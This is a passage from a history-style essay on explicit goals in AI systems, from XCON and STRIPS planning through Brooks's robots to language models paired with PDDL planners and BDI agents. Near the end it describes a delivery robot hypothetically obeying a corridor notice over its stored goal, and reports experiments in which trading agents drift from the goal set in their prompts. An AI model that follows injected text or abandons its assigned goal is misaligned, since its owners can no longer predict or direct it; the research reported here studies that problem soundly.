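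Another common complaint about expert systems was brittleness, meaning that a program works well on the cases its designers foresaw and then fails abruptly on others, often with no sign that anything is wrong. XCON had this problem in July 1980. About one order in five lacked necessary parts, and XCON added them. A factory manager complained that this made the diagrams useless for assembly. The factory wanted to build what it could from the parts on the order while someone asked the customer about the rest. McDermott was shocked, because adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building XCON. The repair took about 50 rules and less than a month of one person's work. XCON could not have detected the problem itself, because it had no representation of what the factory used its diagrams for.

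### What the upkeep cost

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change. Half of its 6,200 rules changed each year, or about 12 every working day. Digital was writing a successor in a new language, RIME, that would be easier to change.

The first maintenance group had 12 people, and its programmers each needed about three months to learn the rule language. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside Digital, Stephen Polit says maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital eventually trained its maintainers with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

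XCON was still worth having. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives the usual figures of 80,000 orders by 1986, 95–98% accuracy, and estimated savings of $25 million a year. A hundred maintainers at $100,000 each would have cost $10 million a year, so the savings could have been much smaller and still covered them. But few organisations had a problem this large and repetitive. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, describe their program as one of very few rule-based expert systems to have gone into operation.

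Much of the cost also came from changes to the products. Any configurator, rule-based or not, would have needed updating whenever Digital introduced a new disk drive. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) cite Digital's estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and report that some of AT&T's telephone equipment changed at nearly that rate. Their system, PROSE, kept product descriptions separate from the procedures that used them and automatically flagged many contradictions. Product experts could read the descriptions with a little help. This is the builders' own assessment, but it suggests that some of XCON's trouble came from how Digital had organised the rules.

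The goal was easy to write in both programs. "Produce a complete, working system" is one line, and the thousands of rules were there to achieve it.

### A billion steps from thirty switches

XCON avoided most searching because it had a rule for nearly every situation. A planner needs fewer rules but has to search, and in the 1980s searching was often too slow. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) write that programs reasoning from first principles were usually too slow for large practical problems and were used only for research.

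Tom Bylander showed in the early 1990s that faster computers would not fully solve this. He studied propositional STRIPS planning, in which a state is a list of facts, such as On(A,B), each either true or false. With n facts there are up to 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan can have almost that many steps.

Imagine a row of switches that are all off, with the goal of having them all on. A switch can be turned on only if every switch to its right is already on, and turning it on turns all of those off. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, three switches go through

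000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111,

which takes seven moves. In general n switches take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With 30 switches, 30 short operators and a goal that anyone can read, the shortest plan has 1,073,741,823 steps.

Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. Planning belongs in this class because a program can check whether a plan exists without storing the plan. It tries each state as a possible halfway point, checks whether a plan exists for each half, and keeps splitting the halves. With 30 on-off switches, it would need to store at most about 30 halfway points at once, but it might run for longer than the age of the universe.

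"Complete" means that a program can quickly translate every other problem in the class into a planning problem. A method that solved every STRIPS problem quickly could therefore also quickly work out, for example, which player can force a win in the board game Hex on a board of any size. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Bylander's result holds even if every operator has only two preconditions and two effects.

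But it concerns the hardest cases, and many planning problems are much easier. With thirty blocks, for example, anyone can build the required towers in at most 60 moves by first putting every block on the table and then stacking them. Finding the shortest plan is hard, but an owner may not need the shortest one.

From the late 1990s, planners exploited this with heuristics, which are quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal. A popular one ignores the delete lists of the operators, so that a fact stays true once an action has made it true. Take the Sussman anomaly again, where C is on A and the goal is On(A,B) and On(B,C). The planner compares the two possible first moves:

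| First move | Estimated moves left | Actual moves left |
|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 2 | 2 |
| B onto C | 3 | 4 |

The second estimate is too low because the planner assumes that B will still be on C even after a move takes it off, but the planner still chooses the right move. It also relies on the stored goal more than STRIPS did, since it computes every estimate from that goal, so the estimates change if the owner changes the goal.

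Fast Downward, by Malte Helmert, won the main track for classical planners at the 2004 planning competition. LAMA, which Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal built on top of it, won the corresponding track in 2008. LAMA also looks for landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan, such as Clear(A) in the Sussman anomaly. Such planners solve many problems with far more states than anyone could list, but they can still fail badly. For example, a planner that ignores the delete lists estimates that the 30 switches are only 30 moves from the goal.

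Slow planning is a good explanation for decisions people made in the 1980s and 1990s, but a weaker one for what happened after 2012. Planners had improved a great deal by then, though people still had to write the operators.

### Allen, a robot without a map

Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objected to stored goals and models themselves. His robot Allen, from the mid-1980s, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers of control:

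1. The first layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object, and a stronger push if the object was closer.
2. The second layer made Allen wander, by choosing a new random direction about every ten seconds.
3. The third layer looked for distant open places and steered towards them, overriding the random direction.

All the layers ran at the same time, and each could use the sensors directly. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture, because a higher layer took over, or subsumed, part of what a lower one was doing. If the third layer broke down, Allen could still wander without bumping into people.

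Shakey's software would have recorded the position of a box and made a plan based on it, and the plan would have failed if someone moved the box. Brooks's robot Allen kept no such record. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, since it is always current and a robot can look again. He also thought that researchers who gave a program predicates such as On and INROOM had already done the hard part by deciding which features of the scene mattered. He saw no need for a robot to choose from a central store of goals, because its purposes could be implicit in its layers.

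Allen did store some goals. Its third layer stored a target direction and measured the robot's movement to check whether avoiding obstacles had pushed it off course. But its memory contained no explicit statement of a goal such as "explore the building".

In *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, Pattie Maes describes a robot by Maja Matarić that followed walls. One module steered it towards the wall when it was too far away, and another steered it away when it was too close. Neither contained the goal of following the wall. Maes argues that systems like this are more robust than centrally organised ones because no single part is critical. She accepts that goals may be visible only in an agent's behaviour, and considers robustness more important than a user's ability to inspect the agent and find what is responsible for a given action. This was a judgement about priorities, and she didn't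 report a comparison.

In 1991 the philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* He agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, as long as the creature's senses are tuned to what matters for the task. But he argued that this works only where the present situation contains enough information to determine the next action. A cook following a recipe, or someone taking precautions against a future danger, has to act on things that no sensor can detect. Kirsh also argued that concepts make perception and learning easier. A creature that classifies very different-looking things as food can apply what it learns about one to the others.

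The delivery robot from the earlier sections supports Kirsh's argument. If Ana types that a parcel should go to room 12, the robot has to store the destination, because nothing it can see in the post room indicates where to take the parcel. A programmer could have added a fourth layer to Allen that stored a destination, but that layer would have contained an explicit goal.

Brooks's approach was faster and coped better with moved furniture and passing people. His robots worked in ordinary offices, which Shakey never did, but their tasks were much simpler. Many later designers combined the two approaches. Garret, of the Remote Agent team, had earlier helped develop robots with three layers: fast reactions at the bottom, a planner at the top, and an executive connecting them.

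### Labels instead of definitions

Neither written rules nor hand-built layers gave programs a reliable way to recognise ordinary objects. Harnad had suggested using neural networks for this, and in 2012 a network did it on a large scale. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered it in the ImageNet contest, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct answer was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

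Nobody had written a definition of a leopard. People had labelled about 1.2 million photographs, and a training algorithm adjusted the network's 60 million weights to reduce a penalty,

−ln(probability the network gave to the correct label).

If the network gives "leopard" a probability of 0.2 for a picture of a leopard, the penalty is 1.61. At 0.8, it is 0.22. The labels and the penalty formula defined the goal of training, but the finished network did not need them to classify pictures.

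Learning from labelled examples eased the knowledge acquisition bottleneck because labelling a picture of a leopard takes far less skill than explaining how to recognise one. It would have helped Digital less, because a new disk drive comes with a manual but no past orders to learn from.

From 2013 the company DeepMind also trained agents to act. They learned to play Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. The 2013 version learned seven games and beat earlier methods on six. In 2015 the same design, trained separately on each of 49 games, reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29. A programmer using PRS would have had to write a library of procedures for every game.

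For each possible action, the network estimated the total future reward, with later rewards counting for a little less. During training, the algorithm moved each estimate towards

reward now + 0.99 × the best estimate for the next moment.

If an action earned 1 point and the best action after it was worth 3, the new target was 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. After training, the agent nearly always took the action with the highest estimate. A person reading those estimates might see 4.2 for firing and 3.9 for moving left. The numbers show what the agent is about to do, but not which aliens it expects to hit or why it prefers them.

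The training goal wasn't quite the score either. To use the same settings for all the games, DeepMind counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, so hitting a target worth 1,000 points earned the agent the same reward as hitting one worth 10. Anyone who assumed the agent was trying to maximise the on-screen score could have wrongly predicted which target it would choose. An owner who wanted it to spare one kind of alien would have had to change the reward and train the agent again, rather than edit a stored condition. In the 2015 work, training took 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play, for each game.

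### AlphaZero kept the winning condition

Some learned systems kept part of their goal as an explicit rule after training. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its programmers supplied the rules, including what counts as a win. To choose a move, it searched through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest which moves to examine and to estimate who was winning. If the search reached the end of a game, the program used the rules to score the position as a win, draw or loss.

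AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero's neural network let it search far less, much as XCON's rules had done for XCON, but AlphaZero had learned its knowledge instead of getting it from experts.

Its winning condition was therefore readable and part of the program that chose the moves, but changing it would still have been risky. Suppose an owner rewrote the rule so that the checkmated player wins. The search would score finished games by the new rule, but for all other positions the network would still estimate the chances of winning ordinary chess. The program would probably keep steering towards strong positions until checkmate was close enough for the search to find. The owner would need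 to retrain the network for the edit to work properly.

Chess also lacks the difficulties that held back symbolic systems elsewhere. Its rules are short and never change, and a program can keep track of the pieces without a camera.

### Whether researchers abandoned explicit goals

Researchers kept working on explicit goals after most of the money and attention moved to other approaches, which also became the default choice for new projects. Botti points out that research on agents with beliefs, goals and plans had its own journals and societies, and from 2002 an annual conference that merged several earlier ones. Planning researchers went on holding competitions and improving their programs, and NASA still flies planning software.

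People made that choice mainly on performance and cost. Researchers scored ImageNet systems by wrong labels, Atari systems by points, and competition planners by problems solved and the time or quality of the plans. These were reasonable measures, and learned systems clearly won at recognising images. But none of these tests measured whether a system's owner could read its goal, predict what it would do, or redirect it without weeks of retraining.

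Symbolic AI researchers had done little to measure this either. MYCIN's best-known evaluation tested its prescriptions but not its explanations. At AT&T, Wright and colleagues reported that experts could understand the product descriptions, but did not test how well they could predict the results of an edit. A fair trial would have given operators two systems that performed equally well, one with a stored goal and one without, and asked them to predict each system's next action and then change its task. Because there were so few trials of this kind, developers who later returned to written goals for language models had little evidence of how useful a readable goal was.

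## Language models joined to planners and intention structures

A planner needs its goal in a formal notation, which few people can write. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. It can work from an ordinary sentence, but it has no stored goal that its owner can read. Since 2023 researchers have built two kinds of hybrid system to get the benefits of both. Some use a language model to translate a person's instruction into a goal and a planner to search for actions. Others keep beliefs, goals and intentions as data in an ordinary program, which calls a language model for part of the work.

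### From an instruction to a PDDL goal

A planning problem in PDDL consists of two files. The domain file contains the predicates and operators, which stay the same from task to task. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, describe a pipeline that divides the work as follows:

1. A person writes the domain file, and one sample problem with both an English description and the matching problem file.
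2. A user describes a new problem in English.
3. The language model, GPT-4, reads the description and the sample and writes a new problem file.
4. Fast Downward, an ordinary planner, searches for a plan.
5. The language model puts the plan into English, or a robot carries it out.

Shakey's language program had translated commands into formulas in 1971, but only for a narrow range of sentences. In a demonstration by Liu and colleagues, a user asked a home robot to put a mustard bottle in the pantry and throw away an empty soup can. GPT-4 wrote the goal

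```
(and (at mustard-bottle pantry) (at soup-can recycle-bin))
```

and added a line telling the planner to minimise the total cost. The planner had the robot throw away the can on its way to the pantry, at a cost of 22. When GPT-4 planned the job by itself, it took the bottle to the pantry first and went back for the can, at a cost of 31.

The team also tried 20 tasks in each of seven domains. The table gives the share for which each method produced a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest:

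| Domain | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Blocks world | 30% | 90% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
| Building towers by climbing on them | 0% | 20% |
| Changing tyres | 15% | 90% |

Without the sample problem, the pipeline solved nothing in any domain. Most of the other failures came from faulty problem files. In the floor-tile domain, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, so no plan existed. The planner reports failure in such cases, so an owner finds out about the mistake, but if a faulty file still has a solution, the planner solves the wrong problem without warning.

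### One tower, six possible orders

Take the three blocks again, with C on A, and A and B on the table. The owner types "Stack all the blocks in one tower", and the language model writes:

```
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

The planner accepts this goal and returns the three-move plan from the Sussman anomaly: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The arm builds a tower, so the owner may not notice the error. But three blocks can form a tower in six orders, and this goal allows only one. Since C was already on A, moving B onto C would have done what the owner asked in a single move.

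Two unnecessary moves do little harm. But if A is too heavy for the arm to lift, the planner would report that the goal is impossible, even though the arm could still easily carry out the owner's request with A at the bottom.

In the simplest form of PDDL, a goal is a list of facts that must all be true. No fact about an individual block is true in all six towers, so no such list can express the request, and the model has to pick an order or refuse. Fuller versions of PDDL can express it as "exactly one block is on the table":

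```
(exists (?x) (and (on-table ?x)
  (forall (?y) (or (= ?x ?y) (not (on-table ?y))))))
```

Fewer owners could read this, and language models make more mistakes with complicated goals. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found that models often wrote goals that were both convoluted and wrong. They got better results by asking for simple goals and telling the models to avoid quantifiers such as "exists" and "forall". These instructions are sensible for most goals, but for the tower they steer the model towards a fixed order.

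### Goals that parse, can be solved and are correct

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a translation keeps the meaning. It pairs 145,918 English descriptions with correct problem files in three domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, and painting floor tiles. Because many different files can describe the same problem, a program compares graphs rather than text. It turns the translated file and the correct one into graphs of objects and facts, adds every fact that must be true once the goal is reached, and checks whether the two graphs match.

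The researchers put GPT-4o's problem files through three tests:

| Test | Files that passed |
|---|---|
| A program can parse the file | 96.1% |
| A plan exists | 94.4% |
| The file describes the right problem | 24.8% |

About three-quarters of the solvable files therefore described the wrong problem. Zuo and colleagues point out that earlier work, including LLM+P, relied on checking whether a planner could solve the generated file, and a file unrelated to the user's instruction can pass that check.

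The 24.8% score understates GPT-4o's understanding. A file also failed if its initial state was wrong, and models often added object types that the domain didn't use. Scores rose a great deal when the researchers ignored those types. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, also found that 3,086 of the benchmark's floor-tile descriptions, half of that test set, contradict their own reference files. Even a perfect translator would fail on those problems, about 19% of all the test problems.

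When a description doesn't name particular blocks, the benchmark accepts any order as correct. One of its samples is a request for five blocks in one tower, which they already form. A goal that reverses their order would count as correct, although the robot would need five moves to rebuild a tower that already met the request.

Newer models do much better on an easier task. Balyo and colleagues, who work for a company that uses planners to test video games, gave six models from 2025 the domain, a list of objects and a wish in plain English. The models had to write only the goal, because a program can read the initial state from the game. They translated 92% to 96% of the 90 wishes correctly. The best and worst models differed by only about four answers, so the test is too small to rank them.

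Half of the 90 wishes had no proper translation, for example because the domain lacked a suitable predicate, and the correct response was to say so. Each model still wrote a goal for two to four of these 45 wishes. A planner given such a goal would pursue something the person had not asked for. An earlier prompt had produced many more of these goals, and the researchers reduced the number by listing reasons why a wish might be impossible to express.

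Asking a model to review its own translation can introduce errors. Vaccarino and colleagues tried this with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on problems in logic, constraint solving and planning. The reviews made 11.8% of the correct specifications incorrect. The team's repair program, DRAGO, finds faults with fixed checks and asks the model to correct only those. For planning, it compares the number of objects in the description with the number in the file, and tests whether each goal fact would be reachable if actions never deleted any facts. It keeps a correction only if the checks then find fewer faults. DRAGO made 1.3% of the correct specifications incorrect and raised accuracy by 12.9 percentage points compared with no repair. But the goal with the fixed tower order would pass both checks, since it includes all three blocks and each of its facts is reachable.

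Reliable tests of meaning still cover only a few simple domains. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) applies them to the same three domains as Planetarium, and evaluates generated files for depots, logistics and satellites only by their structure.

### Planning without a planner

The original reason for adding a planner was that language models planned badly. That has changed. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compared the two on 360 new tasks from eight competition domains, and later added newer models. Each language model received the domain and problem files and had to write out a plan without using any tools. The planners had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor. In a second round, the researchers replaced every name in the files with a random string:

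| Solver | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the planner Scorpion Maidu, which had won its track at the 2023 planning competition. Gemini's lead came from particular domains. It solved all 45 tasks in a domain about fetching spanners, where the planner solved 30. In a domain about planetary rovers, it solved only 16 of 45, while the planner solved 31. The language models used far more computing power and energy than the planner.

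The random names made no difference to the planners, which use only the preconditions and effects. Every language model that had solved any problems with the original names scored lower, so the models were also using the words' ordinary meanings. This helps when the names are apt. But if a programmer had named the action that closes a valve "open", a planner would still use it correctly, while a language model might not.

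Some of the results may reflect memory, because Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised familiar puzzles in its written reasoning despite the random names. But it lost only seven tasks in total across the four domains it never recognised, so memory can't explain most of its success.

How much a planner still adds depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports tests on PlanBench, a set of mostly shorter problems. GPT-5.4 with a PDDL pipeline solved every problem in three of the four domains and over 90% in the fourth, but it did much worse alone. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% with or without the pipeline.

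### Checking a plan from outside

A language model's plans are not guaranteed to be correct, so Corrêa and colleagues tested every plan with a program called VAL. Starting from the initial state, VAL checks each action's preconditions and updates the facts, then checks whether the goal holds at the end. If a plan failed, they counted the task as unsolved.

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed using such checks to improve plans as well as to reject them. In their scheme, LLM-Modulo, the language model suggests a plan and outside programs called critics look for faults. If they find any, they send the model a list and it tries again. GPT-4 alone solved only about a third of small blocks-world problems, but with VAL as the critic and up to 15 attempts it solved 82%. In a delivery domain it reached 70%. When the researchers disguised the names in the blocks world, GPT-4 solved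 only about 10%. The loop can therefore stop a bad plan from reaching the robot, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will find a good one.

VAL also checks plans only against the goal in the file. Suppose the model reads the owner's sentence about the tower and suggests moving B onto C. VAL tests this plan against (on a b) and (on b c) and rejects it, although it is the best plan for what the owner asked. The model then has to propose the three-move plan instead.

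An owner who wants to change the goal can edit either the formula or the original sentence. Editing the formula works as it did in STRIPS. If the owner edits the sentence, the language model has to translate it again and may change other parts of the goal. Balyo and colleagues note that the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. It is safer to keep the formula, show it to the owner for approval, and make later changes there.

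The planner and VAL work only from the problem file, so the owner also has to ask where the facts in it came from. In LLM+P they came from the user's description. If the owner forgets to mention that C is on A, the planner may produce a plan that puts B onto C and then A onto B. That plan passes every check, but the second move fails because A is underneath the other two blocks.

### Which parts of a BDI agent can be learned

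In the second kind of hybrid, the program itself keeps a record of what the agent believes and intends. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, survey such systems according to which part of the BDI cycle the learned model handles. What a person can still read depends on that choice:

| Part of the cycle | What a learned model could do | What remains readable |
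|---|---|---|
| Forming beliefs | turn images or messages into beliefs | the beliefs, but not why the model formed them |
| Generating desires | suggest possible goals | the list of suggestions |
| Choosing intentions | pick which goals to pursue | the chosen goal, but not the basis for the choice |
| Acting | write or select the next steps | the goal, and the steps if the program stores them |

If the learned model only forms beliefs, the rest of the agent can work like PRS. An owner can read why the robot took the ramp, even if its belief that the lift was broken came from a network's judgement of a photograph. If the model also chooses the intentions, the stored record shows what the agent decided but not why.

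Many language-model agents store their description of the world as ordinary text, which Agiollo and Omicini treat as a kind of belief. Anyone can read "the parcel should be upstairs by now", but an ordinary program needs a language model to judge whether that sentence satisfies the goal in(parcel,room12).

Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, propose a more exact format that stores beliefs, desires and intentions as linked records. They also drew up 18 questions that people should be able to answer using the records, including which desire an intention fulfils, which beliefs led to a desire, and what the agent believed at a given time. The answer to the last question would help a technician after a delivery, when a PRS-style intention stack is empty. MYCIN answered similar questions from the rules it had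 run. If a language model writes the justification for an intention, however, nothing guarantees that the justification influenced the choice.

Agiollo and Omicini worry that developers will drop beliefs, goals and intentions because language models perform well without them. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, argues for keeping them to control the model. The model may suggest goals and draft plans, but ordinary software decides whether to adopt them, tracks their progress and decides when to reconsider them. A rule can require a person to approve a suggested goal before it becomes an intention.

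Nowaczyk illustrates this with an agent that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, the agent adopts the goal of finding the cause. A language model suggests that fast charging in hot weather is to blame and proposes a simulation. Other software checks the proposal against its rules and runs the simulation. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent reduces the vehicle's power, which is easy to reverse. If any check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle and calls a person. Nowaczyk gives no test results for this example.

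### A robot that asks for goals

James Kirk, Robert Wray, John Laird and Peter Lindes built and tested a system of this kind with Soar. Their simulated robot had to learn jobs such as tidying a kitchen and putting away groceries. It knew how to move objects and open doors, but not where things belonged. For each object without a goal, it went through a cycle like this:

1. The agent describes the situation to a language model, for example that it is tidying a kitchen and sees a mug on the counter, and asks for several possible goals.
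2. It checks whether it can understand each answer, whether the objects mentioned are in the room, and whether it can do what the answer requires.
3. If an answer fails, the agent tells the language model what was wrong and asks for another.
4. The language model picks the most suitable of the remaining goals.
5. The agent asks a person whether this is the right goal, such as that the mug is in the dishwasher and the dishwasher is closed. If the person says no, it tries another.
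6. The agent stores the goal, works out the actions and carries them out. The next time it does the job, it can use what it has learned without asking.

The robot completed 77% to 94% of the work without the fifth step, depending on the job, and 100% with it. The perfect score is less surprising because the person who answered the questions knew where the objects were supposed to go. The more useful result is that people mostly had to say yes or no instead of explaining each goal. But a kitchen with 40 unfamiliar objects could still require 40 questions, and someone who got bored and answered yes to everything would not catch the robot's mistakes.

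The four questions have good answers here. The goal is a short statement that a person has read. It governs what the robot does, because the language model can affect the robot's movements only by suggesting goals. If a person changes the goal before the robot acts, the mug ends up in a different place. The second step checks the goal's words against the robot's surroundings, and rejects a goal about a dishwasher if the robot can't find one.

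### When the goal is only part of the prompt

In many other language-model agents, the program puts the goal in the prompt (the text the model receives), and the model writes the next action itself. The model's behaviour also depends on its training, earlier messages and whatever its tools return. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast such agents with older ones that ran on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans.

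Suppose the program in Ana's delivery robot stores the goal in(parcel,room12) and shows it to the language model before every step. In the corridor, the camera picks up a notice that reads "All parcels to reception". The model might treat the notice as an instruction and turn the robot around. The stored goal would still be room 12, and anyone who read it would expect the parcel there.

In 2025 Rauno Arike and three colleagues measured how far agents depart from a goal given in their prompt. Each agent traded shares for a simulated company and was told to pursue one goal, such as lower emissions. It then came under pressure to pursue another, such as profit. In the harder versions, the agent spent a long period on a different goal before it had to switch to the assigned one. The researchers recorded which goal its trades served and whether it failed to sell shares that no longer suited its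 assigned goal.

The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest version. All four models drifted to some extent. This drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat earlier patterns as the text became longer. For instance, an agent that had spent a long time buying for profit might keep doing so.

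When Achyutha Menon and colleagues repeated the trading game with newer models in 2026, most kept to their goal under pressure. But many of them drifted when they took over partway through from a weaker agent that had already drifted. The assigned goal was in the prompt throughout, so reading it would not have revealed the drift. Both experiments tested goals given in prompts, so they don't show how often an agent would drift if separate software checked its actions against a stored intention.

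Nowaczyk recommends putting such a check between the model and its tools to refuse any action that breaks a fixed rule. For the delivery robot, a programmer could block the command to open the gripper unless the robot believes it is in the room named in the current intention. This would stop the robot from leaving the parcel at reception, but the robot could still wait there all afternoon holding the parcel, because no rule requires it to make progress.
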